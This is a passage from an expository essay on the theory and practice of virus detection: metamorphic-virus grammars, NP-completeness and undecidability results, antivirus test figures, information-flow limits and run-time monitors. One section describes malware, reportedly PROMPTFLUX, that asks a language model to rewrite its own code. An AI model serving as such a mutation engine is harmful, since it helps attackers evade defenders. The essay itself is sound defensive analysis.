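The membership problem also assumes that the defender knows the grammar. Someone has to work it out from samples, and a new virus may need a new grammar. In addition, no algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they generate any string in common. So even where membership is easy to decide, there is no general way to check a virus's grammar for false positives, meaning strings that a grammar for harmless programs can also generate.

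### Rules that change the rules

In Filiol's model, a metamorphic virus changes its rewriting rules as well as its text. He represents it as a grammar whose strings are themselves grammars, each of which produces further forms of the virus. *Extended Recursion-Based Formalization of Virus Mutation* uses the same model and shows that versions of the recursion theorems hold for grammars.

Changing the rules can make detection harder if the individual grammars are simple, but it does not take the problem beyond class 0. An algorithm can list every variant by alternating between generating new grammars from the top-level grammar and generating strings from the grammars it already has. Any set that an algorithm can list has an unrestricted grammar, so a single grammar with fixed rules could produce the same variants.

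Filiol also describes a prototype and states that detecting it is undecidable. He argues that its rules include a small system whose word problem is known to be undecidable, and that any system containing an undecidable one is itself undecidable. The second claim is false. If we add rules to an undecidable system that let every letter appear or disappear anywhere, any string can be turned into any other, and the answer to the word problem is always yes. Detecting the prototype may still be undecidable, but the proof sketch does not establish this. Filiol limits the claim to detectors that examine a program's text, and leaves open whether monitoring its behaviour would work better.

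### Does a two-level grammar make a virus undetectable?

Augusto proposes a more compact model of metamorphism based on *van Wijngaarden grammars*, which computer scientists used in the 1970s to define the programming language ALGOL 68. The upper level of such a grammar contains rule templates with names that stand for values, and the lower level specifies which values each name may take. Filling in a template means replacing every occurrence of a name with the same value. In one of Augusto's examples, the name ALPHA can stand for any of 26 letters. The grammar produces strings such as aaa and zz but never aab, because every letter in a string must be the same. A finite number of templates can yield infinitely many rules if a name has infinitely many possible values.

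Augusto calls a virus "purely metamorphic" if a van Wijngaarden grammar generates all its forms, and argues that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a form of such a virus. The argument relies mainly on a theorem Michel Sintzoff proved in 1967, that van Wijngaarden grammars can generate exactly the same sets of strings as unrestricted grammars. The membership problem is therefore undecidable for *some* van Wijngaarden grammars.

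Detection is decidable for some purely metamorphic viruses. The grammars in Augusto's definition can generate any set that an algorithm can list, including a set with only one string. A virus that always copies itself exactly therefore meets the definition, and a scanner can detect it by checking for that one string.

Augusto's examples do not close this gap. One grammar generates repetitions of a single letter, and another generates assignments such as "age := 55". Simple algorithms can recognise both sets. A further grammar, meant to show how easily one can construct an unsolvable decision problem, generates only the string "a". The grammar is ambiguous because that string has infinitely many derivations, but membership is still easy to decide.

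The paper also has to show that the variants keep their function, because otherwise they would not be forms of the same virus. Augusto argues that van Wijngaarden grammars preserve meaning naturally, since they keep each value attached to its type. But the assignment grammar produces both "a := 0" and "age := 55", which have the same structure but do different things.

Augusto calls metamorphic viruses "virtually undetectable" by antivirus products on the market but reports no test of any product. Augusto ends the paper by challenging such a product to include the Turing machine that decides the grammar's language. That machine exists only if the language is decidable, in which case the virus is detectable in principle.

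### Comparing meaning instead of text

Defenders can also look for what the variants have in common. One way is to *normalise* programs by bringing them into a standard form before comparing them. In the example with xy, this means applying the rules in reverse:

$$aaxay \Rightarrow axay \Rightarrow xay \Rightarrow xy.$$

Every variant simplifies to xy, and no other string does. In general, if simplification always ends and gives the same result whichever rule one applies first, then two strings are variants of each other exactly when they simplify to the same string. If it is undecidable whether two strings are variants under a system of rules, then no finite set of simplifying rules for that system can have both properties, because simplifying the two strings and comparing the results would decide the question.

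Virus Bulletin (2004) quotes Lakhotia and Singh's observation that "a virus writer is confronted with the same theoretical limit" as antivirus technology. In Filiol's summary, the magazine builds on this to argue that a metamorphic virus must analyse its own code to rewrite it, so it can use only disguises that it can undo, and a defender could undo them in the same way. Filiol replies that a virus can spend much longer on this than a commercial scanner can. There is also a theoretical objection, which is that W and Gen do not have to analyse their own code, because W changes only a marked part of its text and Gen builds each form from a number.

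Another approach is to describe a behaviour and look for programs that contain it, however their code is written. In *Semantics Aware Malware Detection*, Christodorescu (2005) presents a tool for this, developed with Jha, Seshia, Song and Bryant. Researchers write a template by hand for a behaviour such as unscrambling hidden code or sending mass emails. The tool translates a suspect program into a simpler, processor-independent language and compares the result with the template. It returns "yes" or "don't know", because deciding in every case whether a program matches a template would solve the halting problem.

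Selçuk and colleagues report a test of the tool on 21 email worms, seven variants from each of three families. It recognised every variant of Netsky and Bagle but missed all seven of Sober, because the prototype could not match calls to a particular Microsoft software library. Christodorescu reports no false positives among 2,000 harmless Windows programs, but Selçuk and colleagues say the tool could not disassemble 2.22 per cent of its harmless sample.

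The researchers also generated variants of one Bagle worm automatically, using three kinds of change that left its function unchanged. The tool found all the variants in the first two groups and 95 per cent of those in the third. An ordinary virus scanner found 75 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second. The tool was slow, taking an average of about 100 seconds for a Netsky variant and 56 for a Bagle variant.

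These results are good evidence that comparing behaviour can work better than comparing text. They are weaker evidence about metamorphic viruses, because people wrote the worm variants and there were only three kinds of automatic change. The zero false positives also depend on the templates, since a template for sending mass emails could match a legitimate newsletter program.

### Giving up precision to gain an answer

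*Abstract interpretation* provides a mathematical basis for such comparisons. It replaces the exact behaviour of a program with a simpler description that omits some details. For example, an analysis might record only whether each number is positive or negative, which is enough to determine that the product of two negative numbers is positive. If the omitted details are chosen suitably, all variants of a virus have the same description.

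This framework can be used to prove which disguises a detector can handle. One such proof shows that Christodorescu's method is *complete* for several common disguises, meaning that they cause no false negatives. The proof covers every variant these disguises can produce, so it is stronger than a test on samples. But it applies to an idealised version of the method, and the prototype's failure with Sober shows that an implementation can still produce false negatives.

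Abstract interpretation can also describe how a program's text changes as it runs. The exact description contains every form a metamorphic program can take, so another program is a variant if and only if it appears in that description. Since there may be infinitely many forms, checking this is undecidable in general. An approximate description can make the check decidable by covering all the real variants and some other programs. In the earlier example, the approximate description "contains an x and later a y" covers every variant of xy but also accepts xaya, which is not a variant.

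The result about isolable viruses means that, for a virus such as W, every decidable description that covers all the variants also covers some programs that behave differently from all of them. A defender can choose a description that wrongly covers only programs nobody uses, as with the search for W's main part.

### Rewriting by a language model

In the models described so far, the rules for rewriting a virus are part of the virus. A program can also send its text to a language model and ask for a new version. In November 2025 Google's Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to rewrite its own source code using Google's Gemini model. It also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. In the version Google analysed, the function for replacing the program's own text was switched off. Google judged that the program was still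 in development and had not been shown capable of compromising a victim's computer or network.

The same report described PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian state hackers had used against targets in Ukraine. It got the commands it ran from a language model but did not rewrite itself. The report is therefore evidence that attackers had used language models inside malware in real operations and that someone was trying to build a metamorphic program with one, but it gives no evidence that such a program had spread successfully.

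When a virus uses a model to rewrite its code, the main difference for a defender is that a sample no longer contains the rules that determine its future forms. Even a complete analysis of the file does not reveal what the model will return, and the model may change. But the virus needs access to a model, either over a network or on the same computer, and a defender can look for that access.

A language model does not guarantee that a new version of a virus will work. Nachenberg pointed out that randomly changed copies of a virus would usually crash, which is why polymorphic viruses used specially designed routines to change their text. A language model's changes are much better than random ones, but they can still introduce errors. If each version is the starting point for the next, a single error in the code that requests or installs a new version can prevent any later versions from being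 produced.

Detecting the variants is still decidable in the mathematical sense when a language model writes them, if each new version has to fit into one reply. A model's output has a maximum length, so there are only finitely many possible versions. A detector with a complete list of them exists in principle, but the list would be far too long for anyone to write down.

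## Is detection still hard when programs are small and computers finite?

The undecidability proofs assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Evans accepts this objection and explains why any yes-or-no question about what a program will do is decidable in principle on a finite computer. If a computer stores b bits in total, including the record of which instruction comes next, it can be in at most 2ᵇ configurations. A program that receives no outside input and is still running after 2ᵇ steps must have repeated a configuration, so it will loop forever. Simulating it for 2ᵇ steps therefore shows whether it ever stops or ever copies itself.

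The trouble is the size of 2ᵇ. The table assumes a simulator that runs a billion steps per second.

| Memory | Configurations | Time to go through them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes | about 4.3 billion | about 4 seconds |
| 8 bytes | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 585 years |
| 11 bytes | about 3.1 × 10²⁶ | about 10 billion years |
| 2 kilobytes | a number with 4,933 digits | a number of years with 4,916 digits |
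| 16 kilobytes | a number with 39,457 digits | a number of years with 39,441 digits |

Evans takes the simplest computers on sale to have 16 kilobytes of memory. His essay mistakenly gives the number of possible configurations as 81 digits long, but even an 81-digit number of steps would be too many to run. Many programs stop or start repeating themselves long before they have gone through every configuration. The total number of configurations matters only for the others, and there is no general way to tell in advance which programs those are.

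Cohen's contradiction also applies to a finite computer, in a weaker form. Suppose a perfect detector for one computer's programs could run on that same computer, with room left for a few more instructions. A contradictory virus built around the detector would also fit, and the detector would be wrong about it. So a perfect detector needs more memory than the computer it protects has available. The simulation method does need more, because it stores both the simulated memory and a counter that can reach 2ᵇ, which takes about b more bits.

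### Limiting the time instead

A defender can also limit the number of steps checked. Running program v in isolation on input x for T steps always shows whether v copies itself within those steps.

The answer covers only those steps and that input. As with the halting problem, a program can wait until step T + 1 to copy itself. It may also copy itself only on some other input. The input includes the date, the files on the disk and any message from the network. If v reads 100 bits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs, and testing a million of them per second would take about 40 million billion years.

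A useful detector would determine whether a program v copies itself within T steps on at least one n-bit input. This is decidable because the detector can try all 2^n inputs. Whether a much faster method exists depends on whether P equals NP, one of the main open problems in mathematics.

### What NP-complete means

If v does copy itself on some input, anyone who knows that input can prove it quickly by running v. Questions with this feature form the class *NP*. More exactly, a question is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate, of at most polynomial length, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A no answer need not have one. The class *P* contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same.

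In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group.

Another problem in NP is *satisfiability*. Its input is a formula whose variables can each be true or false, such as

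$$(x_0 \vee x_1) \wedge \neg x_0 \wedge (\neg x_1 \vee x_2),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Here the answer is yes, with x₀ false and x₁ and x₂ true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, but checking any one of them is quick.

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every question in NP can be translated into satisfiability in polynomial time. The translation describes the run of a certificate-checking program as a formula. The formula has a variable for each bit of memory at each step, and conditions that make each step follow from the one before. Some assignment satisfies the formula exactly when some certificate passes the check.

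A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP can be translated into it in this way, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP itself. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all the others. Translating satisfiability into a new problem is enough to show that the new problem is NP-hard.

A formula with n variables can be translated into time-limited virus detection using a program that reads n bits, evaluates the formula with those values, and infects another program only if the result is true. The program infects on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Time-limited detection is therefore NP-complete if difficulty is measured against the length of v together with n and T.

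| Does program v copy itself… | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| on one given input, within T steps? | about T steps of simulation |
| on some input of n bits, within T steps? | NP-complete |
| on some input, on a computer with b bits of memory and unlimited time? | PSPACE-complete |
| on some input, with unlimited memory and time? | undecidable |

PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, so limiting the memory alone helps less than limiting the time.

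### Identifying a known virus

A scanner that looks for a known virus seems to have an easier job, since its makers have a sample and it examines one file at a time. The job is easy if the virus never changes, because a standard search method finds a pattern of M symbols in a program of N symbols in at most about N + M steps. In *Reliable identification of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete* (2003), the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis considered the problem of deciding whether a mutating virus of limited length, with original form A, will ever turn into a suspect program P.

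His virus has three parts, (f, s, c). The first, f, is the copying routine, which contains a formula S with N variables and never changes. The second, s, is a single true-or-false value that starts as false. The third, c, is a counter that starts at 0. To produce its next form, the virus

1. reads the binary digits of c as values for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false,
2. evaluates S with those values, and changes s to true if S is true, and
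3. adds 1 to c, unless c has already reached 2ᴺ.

Once s is true, it stays true. Spinellis works through a formula with two variables. Adding a third gives the formula above, and the virus then passes through these forms:

| c | x₂ | x₁ | x₀ | Is S true? | Next form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | (f, false, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no | (f, false, 2) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | (f, false, 3) |
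| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | (f, false, 4) |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | (f, false, 5) |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | (f, false, 6) |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **yes** | (f, true, 7) |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | (f, true, 8) |

After eight generations the virus has tried every assignment and reached (f, true, 8). If we add the condition ¬x₂ to the formula, no assignment satisfies it, and the virus ends at (f, false, 8). So the original form (f, false, 0) turns into (f, true, 8) exactly when S is satisfiable.

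The same holds for any number of variables. With 100 variables the virus is still short, because c needs only 101 binary digits, but trying every assignment takes 2¹⁰⁰ generations. A detector that always gave the right answer in polynomial time would decide satisfiability in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

This proves that the problem is NP-hard. Spinellis's title makes the stronger claim that it is NP-complete, which also requires a short certificate for every yes answer. For his own family of viruses, a satisfying assignment is such a certificate, but he asserts without proof that one exists for mutating viruses in general. If the number of generations is unlimited, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, because a virus of limited length could carry out one step of an arbitrary computation in each generation.

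The theorem also concerns which virus a program belongs to, not whether it is a virus. Every triple (f, s, c) copies itself, including a handwritten (f, true, 8) for an unsatisfiable formula, so a detector in Cohen's sense could answer yes to all of them without evaluating anything. Spinellis makes much the same point about "good-enough" detectors. As with Chess and White's virus, a scanner can search for the part that never changes, here f. This takes linear time and wrongly flags only triples that A never produces.

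Spinellis was less sure that searching for f would keep working. It works because f is a long, distinctive pattern, and if a virus also rewrites f, the scanner has only shorter patterns to look for. He estimated that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files is likely to contain any given four-byte pattern by chance. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns, so in that much random data each would appear about four times on average.

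### Variants and static analysis

Metamorphic viruses rewrite their whole text, so they need not contain a fixed f. According to Selçuk and colleagues, Jean-Marie Borello and Ludovic Mé proved in 2008 that deciding whether one program is a metamorphic variant of another is NP-complete. Their proof extends Spinellis's to a particular class of metamorphic viruses and assumes a detector that examines the code without running it. Without some restriction of this kind, the question can be undecidable, because rewriting rules can simulate any Turing machine.

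Limits also help in deciding whether a program will unpack and run hidden code, which is undecidable in general. Selçuk and colleagues report that Bueno and colleagues showed in 2013 that the problem is decidable when either time or memory is limited, and that the time-limited version is NP-complete.

*Static analysis* works out what a program does from its code, without running it. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) showed that a program can be written so that an analyser must solve an NP-hard problem to determine a value the program uses. The program itself obtains that value easily when it runs.

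This result assumes that the analyser needs the exact value and may not run the code. A run-time monitor is unaffected because it can read the value when the program uses it. NP-hardness is also a worst-case property, so heuristics aimed at constructions of this kind can still defeat them with high probability.

### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time detector for one of these problems misjudges some programs, but the theorem doesn't show that those programs are common. The best practical satisfiability solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning* and can solve many formulas with far too many variables for exhaustive search. The solver first looks for values that the formula forces. In the three-variable example, ¬x₀ forces x₀ to be false, x₀ ∨ x₁ then forces x₁ to be true, and ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ forces x₂ to be true. The solver finishes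 without guessing, while Spinellis's virus needs seven generations to find the same assignment. When nothing is forced, the solver guesses a value. If the guess leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which choices caused it and adds a condition to the formula that rules out that combination.

Malware analysts have used solvers on real samples. Selçuk and colleagues describe MineSweeper, a tool that David Brumley and others built to find behaviour that a program shows only under a certain condition, such as a particular date or a command from the network. The tool explores different paths through the program, writes the condition for each path as a formula, and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies it. It found the trigger in every sample its makers tried, taking between 2 and 28 minutes. Real triggers were therefore often easy for a solver to find, but the test is weaker evidence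 about future ones, because the people who wrote those samples probably were not trying to defeat a solver. Brumley and colleagues also warn that attackers can make code arbitrarily hard to analyse.

The main reason to take worst-case results seriously is that an attacker can pick the hard cases, though not every hard case is useful to an attacker. At half a second per infection, the speed of Cohen's first virus, Spinellis's virus with 100 variables would need about 2 × 10²² years to reach its final form, so no scanner will ever be run on a copy that reached that form by spreading. A program that infects only on inputs satisfying a formula is more of a concern, because its author can choose the solution first and build the formula around it, while the defender has to search for that solution.

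Even if P ≠ NP, this might not work. P ≠ NP would mean that every fast algorithm fails on some formulas, but not that anyone can produce such formulas on demand with a known solution. Cryptography relies on the stronger assumption that this can be done, which nobody has proved either.

### What the proofs of 2026 changed

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believed the two classes differ and did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 per cent in response to one AI-generated proof that autumn, then raised it by a point after another.

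The first of these refuted the *exponential time hypothesis*. This was the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for satisfiability with three variables per condition (3-SAT) needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Researchers had used it to argue that many NP-complete problems require exponential time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a faster algorithm, which an internal Claude model found on 16 October without human input. OpenAI independently found one too. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

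$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent now grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, but the running time is still far from polynomial. A month later, John D. Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

None of this gives a scanner a faster method. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that it does no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice.

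The new algorithm also faces a theoretical obstacle. It is fast relative to the number of variables, but translating another problem into 3-SAT can add a great many. If a program reads 100 bits and runs for a million steps, Cook's translation needs variables for every step, so the formula has at least a million. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs would then be quicker than running the new algorithm on the formula. The refutation does mean that nobody can now cite the hypothesis as a reason why a detector must take exponential time, although the NP-hardness proofs never depended on it.

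The second proof concerned an algebraic version of P versus NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains Anthropic's proof that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. Complexity theorists had long regarded such a result as a step towards P ≠ NP, but it covers only calculations built from additions and multiplications, and a detector can use other operations.

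Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes a proof of another long-standing conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than the standard one is NP-hard. Selçuk and colleagues mention approximation as a way to cope with NP-complete problems, and this result limits how much that approach can help. It matters less for detection, where the answer is yes or no and the closest equivalent of an approximation is a detector that is sometimes wrong.

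A proof that P = NP would help defenders only if it came with an algorithm fast enough to use, since a running time of n¹⁰⁰ is impractical even for small inputs. With a fast algorithm, a defender could find out whether a program copies itself within a million steps on any input of a given length, but this check would miss a program that first copies itself after that.

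## What can be detected, prevented or proved in practice?

Antivirus programs stop most of the malicious software that people encounter. This doesn't conflict with the theorems, which rule out only a method that correctly decides whether any given program is a virus. Every working defence does less than that. In *Possible Virus Attacks Against Integrity Programs and How to Prevent Them*, Bontchev (1992) describes three kinds of antivirus program: scanners search files for known viruses, monitors watch what programs do, and integrity checkers look for files that have changed. Many computers also block programs that nobody has approved.

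### What each defence gives up

A scanner that searches for signatures detects only viruses its makers have already seen. Bontchev put the number of viruses at about 1,600 in 1992, with up to 100 new ones a month, and by November 1996 Nachenberg counted more than 10,000 for the DOS operating system alone. For each new virus, somebody had to obtain a sample, choose a signature and send out an update, and until then the scanner missed the virus. Because most viruses were shorter than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of a program, some scanners read less than 8 kilobytes of each file to save time, and so could miss viruses located elsewhere. However, a scanner can catch a virus before it runs and identify which virus it is.

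Emulation can reveal code hidden in a file, but the scanner has to stop the simulation at some point. Selçuk and colleagues describe PolyUnpack, a tool by Paul Royal and others that looks for hidden code and stops after a fixed number of instructions. It lists the sequences of instructions visible in the program's file, then runs the program one instruction at a time and checks whether the instructions in memory appear on the list. If they don't, the program must have produced them while running. PolyUnpack found hidden code in many samples that a popular signature-based tool had missed. It can't find code that appears after the limit. Hidden code also doesn't prove that a program is malicious, since some legitimate programs are compressed too.

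Monitors apply rules about behaviour, so they don't need an update for each new virus. A typical monitor of the early 1990s intercepted any attempt to modify a program file or to bypass the operating system when writing to the disk, and then blocked the attempt or asked the user whether to allow it. But ordinary programs do these things too, and Bontchev warned that users who get used to false alarms are likely to overlook a real one. He considered monitors almost unusable at the time, because personal computers let every program change any part of memory, including the monitor.

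Under Cohen's definition, a virus infects a program by modifying it, so an integrity checker that detects every modified program will detect every infection. The checker stores a checksum for each program, a short number computed from the whole file, and later recomputes it to see whether it has changed. This replaces an undecidable question about behaviour with a simple comparison, but the comparison doesn't show whether a virus or a software update changed the file. The first checksums must come from a clean system, or the checker will record infected files as normal. Most checkers detect an infection only after it has happened, and they usually can't identify the program that introduced it. Comparing checksums also won't reveal a worm that doesn't modify existing programs.

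A computer with an allowlist runs only programs that are on a list of approved ones or that carry a digital signature from an approved author. This blocks unknown viruses along with all other unapproved programs. However, someone has to approve every program, which brings back the original problem of judging what it does. A valid signature shows who signed a program and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed program can still be a virus. An approved program may also interpret other files as instructions. Nachenberg describes viruses written entirely in an application's macro language and stored in its documents, which an allowlist that covers only program files would miss.

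Ken Thompson's compiler, which adds hidden code to new versions of itself, shows how an approved program can undermine later approvals. Cohen proposed a countermeasure that uses the difficulty of program analysis against the virus. The defender writes a new compiler and a new login program, different enough from the old ones that no existing method could recognise them as equivalent in the time a compilation takes. The old compiler would presumably fail to recognise them too, and so translate them without adding anything. The argument is plausible but not a proof, because it depends on how the hidden code recognises its targets.

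If a system keeps running while a virus is being removed, the virus can reinfect programs that have just been cleaned. Cohen suggested isolating a group of users and cleaning their files while everyone else continues to work. Deleting every file written after a certain date removes any virus that arrived later, without having to detect it, but also destroys harmless files. If the virus waited a long time before doing damage, the defender may have to discard the backups too.

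### How well do current products perform?

Independent laboratories tested many security products in the spring of 2026. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covered the most, with 20 products for home users. The laboratory's *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) tested business products against live threats, mostly malicious web addresses. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) reports results from the AV-TEST laboratory, and SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026) covers six business products.

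| Test | Products | Protection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Comparatives, home, March | 20 | 99.09–99.98% of 10,000 samples | 2–54 per product |
| AV-Comparatives, business, March–April | 16 | 95.5–100% of 200 live cases | 0–16 per product |
| Selinger, home, March–April | 14 | 8 products stopped all of more than 12,000 samples | one or two at most for 13 products, among 1.5 million harmless files |
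| SE Labs, business, April–June | 6 | scores of 96–100% | scores of 100% on legitimate software |

The first test also shows how much each stage of protection contributes. The laboratory scanned the 10,000 samples without an internet connection, then with one, and finally ran any sample that the product had not yet detected. On average, a product missed about 880 samples offline and 320 online, but only 21 after the laboratory ran the remaining samples, so monitoring programs as they ran caught most of what the scans missed. The online scans use information on the vendor's servers, which also makes it harder for malware authors to adapt to new detection rules.

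AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) points out that a high detection rate is easy to reach if more false alarms are accepted. In the business tests, Elastic's product, with its detection threshold set to "aggressive", stopped all 1,000 samples in one test and all 200 live cases in another, but raised between 31 and 65 false alarms on uncommon software. Microsoft's product missed seven of the samples and two of the live cases, but raised at most five such alarms. This trade-off applies to a single product at different settings, so one product can still beat another on both measures. Among the home products, Kaspersky missed 3 samples and raised 2 false alarms, while Panda missed 83 and raised 54.

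These percentages describe malware in circulation. For its March test, AV-Comparatives chose recent, common samples and stopped collecting them about a month before testing the products. It also left out some older samples that every product detected, which makes the scores slightly lower. A perfect score means only that a product blocked all the "widespread malicious samples" used, according to AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026). It doesn't predict how the product would do against a program written specifically to defeat it.

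False alarms are harder to measure because nobody has a complete collection of harmless files. AV-Comparatives uses its false-alarm counts to compare products, not to estimate how many harmless files each would flag worldwide. The tests also cover malicious software in general, including many programs that never copy themselves, so a product can score well without being able to tell whether a program is a virus in Cohen's sense.

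### Three conditions for spread

Prevention doesn't have to identify viruses at all. Cohen argued in 1987 that a virus can spread through a whole system if the system has three features:

- *Sharing.* Information can pass from one user to another.
- *Transitive flow.* If information can pass from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Carol, it can pass from Alice to Carol.
- *General interpretation.* Users can run the information they receive as a program.

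Removing sharing confines a virus to the place where it started. Cohen called this policy "isolationism" and concluded that it was the only policy known to be safe that a system could enforce precisely. Under it, nobody can use anyone else's work. Removing general interpretation also prevents infection. A virus cannot infect a system that can only display files, with no way for a file to change a program or affect what the system does. Such a system may be adequate for looking up records, but not for writing software. Making only the lowest level of a computer unchangeable is not enough, because an unchangeable interpreter for the language Basic can still run a Basic program that infects other Basic programs.

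The remaining option is to limit how far information can travel. Cohen's virus on the Univac 1108 didn't violate the Bell–LaPadula policy, which keeps secrets from flowing to lower security levels but lets programs flow to higher ones. The *Biba* model reverses these restrictions to protect integrity, or trustworthiness. Users may not read information of lower integrity than their own or write to information of higher integrity, so a virus can't spread to a more trusted level. If a system applies both policies with the same levels, information can't move between levels, so no one can write a program for the whole system to use.

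A *flow distance* policy instead counts how many times information has changed hands. Each act of sharing adds 1, and the output of a process takes the largest distance among its inputs. If a process at distance 2 receives a file at distance 8, the file arrives at distance 9, and everything the process produces afterwards has a distance of at least

$$\max(2,\ 8+1) = 9.$$

Information becomes unusable once it has been shared more than a set number of times. With a limit of 1, Carol can use a program that Bob wrote but not one that Bob received from Alice. She has to trust Bob, but not his judgement about other people. The limit stops a virus from spreading from user to user indefinitely, which is how Cohen's viruses could reach everyone.

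A *flow list* is more flexible because it records every user who has influenced a file. The system can require, for example, that Alice use only files influenced by both Bob and Carol or by both Bob and Dave. Every permitted combination includes Bob, so he can inspect files for Alice, and the protection depends on how well he does this.

### Do flow limits drift towards isolation?

These labels are accurate only if the system knows which inputs influenced an output. Cohen noted that tracing this exactly is NP-complete, so practical systems make cautious estimates. Suppose Alice's editor opens one of her own files, at distance 0, and a file from Bob, at distance 1. She then saves her own file unchanged. A system that can't tell whether Bob's file influenced hers will label hers 1 to be safe. If this happens repeatedly, files will reach the limit even though they contain nothing from anyone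 else, and users will lose access to them.

Cohen concluded that every imprecise system of this kind becomes steadily less usable until it reaches complete isolation, unless its estimates become exact. This is convincing for labels that can only increase, but too strong in general, because a system with fixed levels can keep the same imprecise limits indefinitely and still allow some sharing. An inspector can also lower a label after checking a file, and Cohen thought that testing and verification should be able to move information to a higher level of integrity. This keeps the system usable but adds some risk, because the inspector may make mistakes.

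Limited measures can also slow a virus. Cohen recommended that administrators of the Unix systems where he recorded sharing use separate accounts for everyday work, so that a program they tried out would not run with their special permissions. He estimated that simple changes in procedure could slow an attack by several orders of magnitude without removing any functions.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

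In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a run-time monitor, which watches a program and stops it before a violation, can enforce only *safety properties*. These have the form "this action never happens". The limit arises because the monitor has information only about what the program has done so far and what it is about to do. If a run violates a safety property, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

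A monitor can take the past into account. To enforce "never send a message after reading the password file", it needs only two states:

| State | Program reads the password file | Program tries to send a message |
|---|---|---|
| not yet read | change to "read" | allow |
| read | stay in "read" | stop the program |

"Every request gets an answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, because any violation occurs at a definite time. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not, because an answer may still come however long the monitor has been running. A monitor that observes only one run also can't enforce a rule that the program's output must not depend on the password, because checking that rule requires comparing runs with different passwords.

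Schneider's condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a monitor must also be able to compute when to step in. Kevin Hamlen, Greg Morrisett and Schneider added computability to the analysis in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006). They compared three ways to enforce a rule about programs:

| Method | What it does | Rules it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | accepts or rejects each program before it runs | those for which it is decidable whether a program obeys the rule |
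| Run-time monitor | stops a program that is about to break the rule | only those for which an algorithm can confirm every violation in finite time |
| Rewriting | changes the program before it runs | some rules of both these kinds and some others; the class matches no standard level of undecidability |

A monitor can enforce some rules even though no algorithm can decide in advance whether a program will break them. But the monitor must intervene in a way the rule permits, so it can't enforce the rule by stopping the program if the rule also forbids stopping.

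Rewriting can go further because it changes what a program can do. For example, a rule might require a program to behave the same whether or not a certain secret file exists. A rewriter can enforce this by replacing every request about that file with the answer "no such file", without working out what the program would have done with the real answer. Evans notes that undecidability doesn't rule out such changes. Redirecting every write to temporary storage, as in his proof, would stop viruses but also prevent useful programs from saving anything. A more selective transformation could allow changes to some files and not others.

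### Two rules about the same action

Suppose a program tries to insert new code into a text editor. A monitor that enforces the rule "no program writes to an executable file" checks the type of the target file and stops the program, without needing to examine the code.

A monitor that blocks infections and nothing else has to determine whether a program X can infect other programs, which no detector can do in every case. If X infects only after finding a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the monitor would have to settle the conjecture. It could wait to see whether X infects anything, but by then X would already have infected another program, such as an editor.

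Because the broader rule would also block software updates and compilers, most systems exempt some trusted programs, such as an installer. The guarantee then depends on those programs behaving correctly. The rule also needs a definition of "executable file", which is hard to write if word processors run the macros in documents.

### Making the program's author prove it safe

A detector has to give an answer about any program that arrives, but a defender can instead refuse every program that doesn't come with evidence of its safety. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s as *proof-carrying code*. It works as follows:

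1. The person who will run the program publishes a precise rule, such as "the program never writes outside its own memory".
2. The author supplies the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The recipient's computer derives from the program's text a logical statement which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the rule.
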